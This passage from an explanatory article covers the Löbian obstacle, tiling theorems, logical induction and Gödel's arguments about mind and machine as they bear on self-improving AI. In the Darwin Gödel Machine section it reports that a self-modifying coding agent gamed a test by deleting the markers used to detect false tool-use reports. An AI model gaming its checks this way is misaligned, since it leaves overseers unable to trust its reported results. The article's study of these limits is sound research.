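Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász took a different approach in 2013 by letting a system assign probabilities to sentences about its own probabilities. Such a system cannot know its own probabilities exactly. One example is the sentence "the system assigns this sentence a probability below 30%". If the system assigns it less than 30% and knows this, it knows that the sentence is true and should assign it 100%. If the system assigns it 30% or more and knows this, it knows that the sentence is false and should assign it 0%.

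Their solution allows a tiny error. If the probability of a sentence lies strictly between a and b, the system is certain that it does. The system can then give the paradoxical sentence a probability of exactly 30%. It is certain that this probability lies within any interval around 30%, such as 29.9% to 30.1%, however narrow, but it is unsure whether the probability is below 30%. They proved that a consistent assignment of this kind exists, but no computer can calculate it.

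Scott Garrabrant and colleagues found a computable method, logical induction, in 2016. A logical inductor revises its probabilities for mathematical sentences day by day, as if they were prices in a market. By definition, no efficient trading strategy can make unlimited profits from these prices while risking only a limited amount. The inductor comes to trust its later probabilities. Conditional on its later probability for a sentence exceeding 90%, its current probability for that sentence is about 90% or more. It also becomes nearly certain that PA has no contradiction shorter than a given length, even if that length grows very fast from day to day, but it never becomes certain of Con(PA) itself.

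These guarantees hold only in the long run, and the early probabilities can be almost anything. They also concern beliefs, whereas an agent that builds a successor has to trust the successor's actions.

### A tiling theorem for agents that maximise expected utility

Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, credit Stuart Armstrong with observing that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. Armstrong had not proved that any probabilistic agent tiles, and they set out to prove that one does. Their agent follows a version of Wei Dai's updateless decision theory. For each observation it might make, it chooses the act with the highest expected utility according to its original probabilities, without revising them in light of the observation. Their main theorem gives conditions under which such an agent never strictly prefers to modify itself.

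Suppose that in the morning a robot can rewire itself so that it will turn left in the evening. The proof compares this with leaving the wiring alone:

1. Rewiring is worth the same as pretending to rewire and then turning left anyway. This is a fairness assumption, by which the world rewards what the robot does and not how its circuits produce it.
2. Pretending and then turning left is worth no more than the best combination of a morning act without rewiring and an evening act.
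3. The robot expects to do at least as well by leaving the evening choice to its own later calculation as by fixing the best combination now.
4. The robot is certain that it will choose the best evening act by its usual rule, and that this act belongs to the best combination. So the best morning act without rewiring is worth at least as much as rewiring.

The theorem also assumes that a modification changes the response to only one observation and cannot force further modifications. The result respects the Vingean principle because the robot does not need to know what it will do in the evening. But Step 3 requires the robot to know the value of its evening act as accurately as if it knew the act. Demski and colleagues say this requirement almost violates the principle, and compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move. They present their results as mathematical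 sketches. The theorem also does not rule out rewiring by a robot that is indifferent between rewiring and not rewiring.

*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* describes the theorem as assuming a coherent prior, meaning that the robot's original probabilities obey the laws of probability, and logical omniscience, meaning that the robot knows every logical consequence of its beliefs. The paper tries to remove the second assumption. If the expectation in step 3 is wrong by at most ε, the robot's preference for rewiring is also at most ε, because the later steps do not enlarge the error. If an agent faces the same decision repeatedly and learns from the results, the average error tends to zero.

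The other steps also depend on omniscience, and the work offers several ways to repair them. One assumes that the agent's choices in different situations are independent. Another has the agent commit to trying every combination of ordinary acts infinitely often, but less and less frequently. This removes the need for assumptions about the values of the acts, though the average reward from each combination must stay constant. The commitment would be dangerous if any combination were disastrous. An average that tends to zero also allows occasional mistakes, and one bad modification may be irreversible.

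### Trust without a proof of soundness

One objection to all this work is that an agent can trust a successor without proving it sound. Mathematicians rely on PA without having proved its soundness in PA, and A1 already acts on its own proofs in T. On this view, A1 should treat A0's proofs as it treats its own.

The reply is that someone has to specify how A1's design should change. If A1 still acts only on proofs in T, a belief about T does not help it approve A0 unless those proofs use the belief. Adding the belief as an axiom leads back to the sequence of theories in which successors need weaker axioms. A1 could also treat "T proves φ" as permission for whatever φ permits, but as Weaver notes, this covers only particular theorems that a successor reports, not every act it might choose.

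Researchers who verify software raise a more practical version of the objection. A system can choose modifications that are easy to check. For instance, it might divide the possible states of the world into finitely many groups, list every possible transition between them, and check that none leads to a bad group. It could also require a safety proof for every modification.

This works when the proof concerns the details of the new program. But the first program in a long series cannot examine the details of the millionth, so it needs a general argument that each program builds only safe successors because it requires a proof of safety first. People use this argument when they say a system restricted to proven modifications is safe, but the obstacle prevents the system itself from using it.

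### Self-improvement without proofs

A second objection is that real systems do not act on proofs. In 2003 Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite raises its expected utility. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) finds that practical systems have replaced this requirement with statistical estimates and tests.

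The Darwin Gödel Machine, which researchers at the University of British Columbia and Sakana AI introduced in 2025, is a clear example. It is a coding agent that rewrites its own code, such as its tools for editing files, but leaves its underlying language model unchanged. The system tests each new version on programming tasks, archives the versions that work and modifies them further. Its score rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages.

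These gains do not address Yudkowsky's concern, which was whether a self-improving system would keep its goals. The tests measured programming ability, and they could be gamed. In one experiment the researchers asked the system to stop agents from falsely reporting that they had used a tool. One version got a perfect score by removing the markers the researchers used to detect false reports.

Defenders of the work on proofs say Yudkowsky's point about accumulating risk also applies to careful human reasoning. They expect that an emulated human mind that wanted to make billions of small changes to itself and keep its values would either lose those values or, after considering the risk, refuse most of the changes it could not formally verify. Critics reply that there are ways to verify a system statistically besides running independent trials, and that a theory of self-trust should start from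 concrete systems that need it. The defenders could offer only toy models, since nobody could write down a general AI system to examine.

The two sides also disagree about who should solve the problem. An AI system that can design powerful successors might be able to work out for itself how to preserve its goals. But it could be much better at programming and mathematics than at judging risk, and in that case it would help if people had already found a solution.

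### Undecidability is a different limit

*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) proves that tests have a limit too. It considers an automatic gate that must accept or reject each proposed update. A program counts as good if, given the input 0, it eventually stops and outputs 1. If the current program is not good, no gate can accept all the good replacements and reject all the others. For any gate, there is a program that runs the gate on the program's own code, then outputs 0 if the gate accepts it and 1 if the gate rejects it, so the gate either accepts a bad update or rejects a good one. A gate that makes random choices and errs at most a third of the time is also impossible.

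A time limit removes this difficulty. If a good program has to output 1 within T steps, a gate can run each candidate for T steps and check the result. The troublesome program now fails, because running the gate takes it longer than T steps. But the gate guarantees only the timed score. Suppose a program can solve ten tasks, all too slowly to count, and each update makes it fast at one task and unable to solve another. After five updates, its timed score has risen from 0 to 5, but it can solve only five of the ten tasks. Moser and colleagues recommend repeating the tests from time to time with a larger limit. The Darwin Gödel Machine also uses limited tests, so this kind of drift is a more realistic danger for it than undecidability.

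Moser and colleagues describe the Löbian obstacle as related to their results, but the two limits differ. Theirs concerns a gate that must judge every possible program correctly. A gate that may reject good updates can avoid all bad ones, for example by accepting only updates that come with a proof in a sound system. A1 may also reject good programs, and it can search for a proof without a time limit, but it still cannot approve A0, even when A0 is an exact copy whose code it has read. An observer with stronger axioms can approve A0 at once, whereas no choice of axioms produces a gate that judges every program correctly.

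Limiting the length of proofs does not remove Löb's theorem either. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) states a bounded version, due to Andrew Critch. Let φ[k] be a statement about a number k. Suppose a system proves, for all k above some point, that if φ[k] has a proof of length at most k, then φ[k] is true. Then for every sufficiently large k, φ[k] has such a proof. So an agent that trusted short proofs of every statement, for every large k, could prove anything.

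## How the two uses of incompleteness compare

Gödel argued in 1951 that anyone who knows a formal system F to be correct can prove more than F does. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found in 2013 that a proof-based agent can approve only successors whose mathematics is weaker than its own. Both conclusions rest on the fact that anyone who knows F is correct also knows Con(F), which F does not prove if it is consistent. Gödel had in mind a person who examines a machine and turns out to be stronger than it, whereas in the 2013 model a machine examines a successor that is supposed to be its equal.

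| | Gödel's argument | The 2013 model |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoner | An idealised mind | A1, an agent that reasons in T |
| Its equal | A machine F* that proves exactly what the mind can prove | A successor A0 that also reasons in T |
| Question | What can the mind know about F*? | May A1 build A0? |
| Missing proof | That F* is correct | That A0's conclusions are true |
| Consequence | Con(F*) is true, but the mind never proves it | A1 does not build A0 |
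| Who could supply the proof | No human being | Anyone who knows that T is sound |

The missing proof restricts the agent more than the mind. A mind equal to F* would still prove theorems but would lack one particular piece of knowledge about itself. A1 can also keep using its own proofs, but under its criterion of action, the gap in its knowledge prevents it from building its equal. However, A1's designers may have stronger axioms and see at once that A0 is safe. If F* contained everything that humans could ever prove, no human could do the same for F*.

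### An agent that can read its own program

A1 is in the position Gödel described for a mind that is a machine. All its mathematics comes from one formal system, which it cannot prove correct. But A1 can print its own program, whereas nobody has a listing of F*, the system that would describe human mathematics.

Gödel discussed this difference with the logician Hao Wang, whose record Koellner quotes in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I*. Gödel thought it highly unlikely that a theorem-proving computer was equivalent to human mathematical intuition. If one was, he said, then either we do not know its exact specification or we do not know that it works correctly. Humans might lack the specification, whereas A1 has A0's specification and lacks only the knowledge that A0 works correctly. A1 can learn from the code which proofs A0 will accept, but not whether their conclusions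 are true.

In the Gibbs Lecture, Gödel also argued that if some problems are absolutely undecidable, mathematics cannot be merely a human creation, because "the creator necessarily knows all the properties of his creatures". A1 seems to be a counterexample to that premise, since it could write every line of A0's program and still be unable to prove that A0 will never derive a contradiction. Gödel could answer that the missing fact is about numbers, which A1 did not create.

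In a footnote, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff hold that any difficulty like the Löbian obstacle applies equally to humans, and that if humans have a way past it, it could be carried over to an AI. Gödel hoped to show that the mind surpasses every machine, in which case humans might have a way past the obstacle that no program could follow. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff therefore take a side on Gödel's disjunction, although the incompleteness theorems support neither side. Their position depends on the assumption that human thought is computable. Gödel was willing to assume this about the brain, which he said "to all appearances is a finite machine", but not about the mind.

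Even if the footnote is right, carrying over the human method might not give A1 what it needs. Suppose engineers copied a mathematician's brain into software. The copy would trust its own reasoning as much as the mathematician did, but if its mathematics were equivalent to F*, no human could prove it correct. An agent that required such a proof would still refuse to build the copy.

### Why the idealised mind may trust itself

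Koellner's axioms for K, the set of sentences that the idealised mind can prove, seem to put the mind in a better position than A1. Kφ means that the mind can prove φ. One axiom is Kφ → φ, which means that whatever the mind can prove is true. The mind can also prove every sentence of this form, because it can prove the axioms. If A1 could prove the corresponding sentences about T, Löb's theorem would let it prove everything, but the idealised mind is simply assumed to avoid this problem.

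In 1933 Gödel wrote down principles for "provable" in order to interpret intuitionistic logic in terms of provability. These principles, which logicians now call S4, include □φ → φ and a rule that every theorem is provable. Gödel saw that provability in a fixed system cannot obey them. *On Logic of Formal Provability and Explicit Proofs* (Nogina, 2014) gives the short argument that S4 does not fit PA. Applying the rule to □φ → φ gives □(□φ → φ). If φ is ⊥ and □ means provability in PA, this says that PA proves its own consistency, which is false. The logic that does fit is GL, as *Mechanizing Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems and Provability Logic* (2026) recounts. Robert Solovay proved that GL captures exactly how the standard provability predicate behaves. GL has Löb's theorem as an axiom and does not have □φ → φ.

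Gödel returned to the problem in the sketch of a 1938 lecture. According to *A joint logic of problems and propositions* (2025), he wanted axioms for proof "in the absolute sense", meaning making a statement evident, rather than for proof in a particular system. His axioms mention individual proofs. One is that if z is a proof of φ, then φ.

Even PA can prove "if z codes a proof of φ, then φ" for any particular number z. If z does code a proof of φ, PA can prove φ by the same steps. If it does not, PA can prove that by calculation, and the implication follows. The difficulty arises only when "z codes a proof of φ" is replaced by "there is a proof of φ", with no particular proof given. The axioms of PA also hold in structures that contain extra numbers beyond 0, 1, 2 and so on. PA cannot rule out that one of these extra numbers passes the test for coding a proof of ⊥, although no actual proof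 corresponds to it. In 1995 Sergei Artemov used explicit proofs to give S4 the interpretation that Gödel had wanted.

The same difference separates the proofs that A0 shows to A1, which A1 can accept, from those that A0 might find later.

Granting the mind a general trust that A1 cannot have may beg the question. *T-BAT semantics and its logics* (2025) describes a dispute about informal proof, the kind that mathematicians write. Some philosophers regard every informal proof as an incomplete sketch of a formal one. Others think the two kinds differ substantially, partly because □φ → φ seems valid for informal provability but is not valid for formal provability. Someone in the first group would ask why the mind is entitled to a principle that each formal system lacks, and answering that minds know their proofs to be sound would repeat the assumption.

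Granting the axioms does not beg the question against mechanism, however. Koellner grants them to the opponents of mechanism to make their case as strong as possible, and their argument still fails, because the axioms are consistent with the mind being a machine. Using the axioms to explain why humans are free of the Löbian obstacle and machines are not would beg the question, because nothing in them requires K to belong to a human.

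Koellner also makes a less obvious concession to the mind by treating K as an operator, which attaches directly to a sentence and not to its code number. The proof of Löb's theorem needs the sentence L, which refers to its own provability. Gödel's method can construct L because "provable in T" is a predicate of code numbers, and a sentence can contain a description of its own code number. The method does not apply to an operator. Koellner has to use an operator in his basic system, since results by Gödel, John Myhill, Richard Montague and Richmond Thomason show that turning K into a predicate there would produce a contradiction.

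*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* objects to this kind of escape. People understand sentences such as "If I know this sentence is true, then 1 + 1 = 2", so a logic that cannot express them is a poor model of human knowledge. Game theorists also need a form of self-reference to define common knowledge, since a fact is common knowledge when it is true and everybody knows that it is common knowledge.

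Koellner has also built DTK, a system with a more flexible theory of truth, in which K can be a predicate. According to Cheng's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorem and the Anti-Mechanist Argument* (2019), DTK is consistent and proves Gödel's disjunction, but it neither proves nor refutes either disjunct, even for statements of arithmetic. So this treatment of the paradoxes of truth does not supply the proof Gödel hoped for.

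### Knowing your code or knowing that you are right

Koellner's basic system, in which Reinhardt's derivation of the disjunction goes through, is called EAT, for epistemic arithmetic with truth. Its axioms for truth apply only to sentences that do not themselves mention truth. Reinhardt also distinguished three versions of the claim that the mind is a machine:

- **Weak:** some machine proves exactly what the mind can prove.
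- **Strong:** the mind knows that some machine does this.
- **Super strong:** there is a particular machine of which the mind knows this.

Reinhardt proved that the weak version is consistent with EAT and that the super strong version is not. To derive the contradiction, suppose the mind knows that a particular machine M proves exactly what the mind can prove. The mind also knows that whatever it can prove is true, so it can prove Con(M), the statement that M never proves ⊥. Then M proves Con(M) too, and by the second incompleteness theorem M is inconsistent. This is impossible, because the mind proves only truths.

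The argument fails if the mind does not know which machine it is, because it can then conclude that some consistent machine matches it but has no particular consistency sentence to prove. Timothy Carlson proved in 2000 that the strong version is consistent with EAT. So a knower can know that it is a machine and that everything it knows is true, as long as it does not know its own program. It could not find the program by a general search either. Cheng points out that, by Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it matches the mind.

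Carlson's result removes the idealised mind's apparent advantage over A1, because a machine can satisfy the same axioms, including the axiom that it knows its knowledge is true.

A1 is closer to the machine that Alexander (2013) constructed in *A machine that knows its own code*. This machine knows exactly which program lists its knowledge. Everything it knows is true, but it does not know that everything it knows is true. Alexander starts with a family of machines. Machine n has the axioms of arithmetic, most of the axioms for knowledge, and the claim that program n lists everything it knows. For most values of n this claim could be false. Kleene's recursion theorem, which allows a program to use its own code, supplies a value of n for which the claim is true. Because the machine's axioms do not include the claim that its knowledge is true, the contradiction in the super strong version does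 not arise.

A1 could not get round the obstacle by making Carlson's trade, giving up knowledge of its own code in return for trust in itself, because it would still have to judge A0's code. Another theorem of Reinhardt's, which Koellner calls an absolute version of the second incompleteness theorem, shows that if a knower knows that a system F proves everything the knower can prove, then the knower cannot prove Con(F). If it could, F would also prove Con(F) and would therefore be inconsistent, so the knower would have proved something false. Thus if A1 satisfied the axioms for K and knew that its successor could prove everything A1 could, A1 could not know that the successor was even consistent, whether the successor was an exact copy or an improved version.

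### Parents and children

The descending sequence from PA+3 to PA uses specific theories. Alexander (2020), in *AGI and the Knight-Darwin Law*, reaches a similar conclusion without assuming that the agents use any particular axioms. He considers idealised machines that know only truths and know all the logical consequences of what they know.

He measures their mathematical knowledge with programs that print other programs. A program counts as a notation if everything it prints is also a notation, and its value is the smallest ordinal greater than the values of everything it prints. A program that stops without printing anything is therefore a notation with the value 0. A program that prints only that one has the value 1, and a program that prints only the program with value 1 has the value 2. A program that keeps printing forever, giving the programs with values 0, 1, 2 and so on in turn,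 has the value ω. A machine's level is the smallest ordinal greater than the values of all the programs it knows to be notations.

Suppose a truthful machine X builds a truthful machine Y, and X knows both Y's code and that Y is truthful. X can write a program P that prints every program Y would ever identify as a notation. X can do this without running Y, by pasting Y's code into P. Because X knows that Y is truthful, it knows that P prints only notations and is therefore a notation itself. The value of P is Y's level. X's level is greater than the value of any program it knows to be a notation, so X's level is higher than Y's.

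No infinite line of truthful machines can have each parent know its child's code and truthfulness, because ordinals cannot decrease forever. Alexander named the result after a biological principle, defended by Charles Darwin, that no organism fertilises itself for endless generations. A machine can still print a copy of itself, but it cannot know that the copy is truthful, because it would then know the same about itself.

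Herreshoff's endless chain of theories, in which each trusts the next, does not contradict this. Every theory in that chain proves the false statement ¬Con(ZF), so an agent that believed its theorems would not be truthful.

The level measures only one kind of ability. A child may be much faster than its parent and better at practical problems, so a line of machines could seem to improve for many generations while its knowledge of ordinals shrank. Choosing the child at random from several candidates does not prevent this decline, because a parent that knows every candidate would be truthful must have a higher level than all of them.

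Alexander finds a way to avoid this problem if a child has two parents, each of which writes part of its program and keeps that part secret from the other. If the parents trust each other, both can trust the child, although neither knows its full code. But each parent then needs a reason to trust the other. If a single ancestor built both parents and could work out the child's code and truthfulness from theirs, the child is still below that ancestor.

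In his 2013 paper, Alexander describes a similar limit for groups of machines. Infinitely many machines can all know one another's code if each knows the truthfulness only of machines below it in an ordering with no infinite descent. If the ordering has an infinite descent, no such group exists, at least when the machines know some elementary facts about ordinals.

### AI proofs and Gödel's disjunction

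In 2018 Koellner used the Riemann hypothesis as an example of a statement whose truth nobody knew. A proof of it, whether by a person or an AI system, would show that PA remains consistent when the hypothesis is added as an axiom. The proof would also put the hypothesis in K, because an idealised mind with unlimited time can follow any proof that a machine finds.

Such a proof does not decide between Gödel's disjuncts. To refute the first, someone would have to show that one machine proves everything in K, and a single theorem is almost no evidence of that. To establish the second, someone would have to find a truth outside K, and a proof only shows that one candidate is in K. It also does not matter whether a machine finds the proof, because the disjunction concerns what is provable with unlimited time. AI can speed up the search, but a machine that works through all possible proofs in set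 theory will eventually print the Riemann hypothesis anyway if it follows from the usual axioms.

The same would be true if AI systems settled every conjecture ever written down. That list is finite, and for any finite list of truths there is a formal system that proves them all, so the result would not show whether the mind is a machine.
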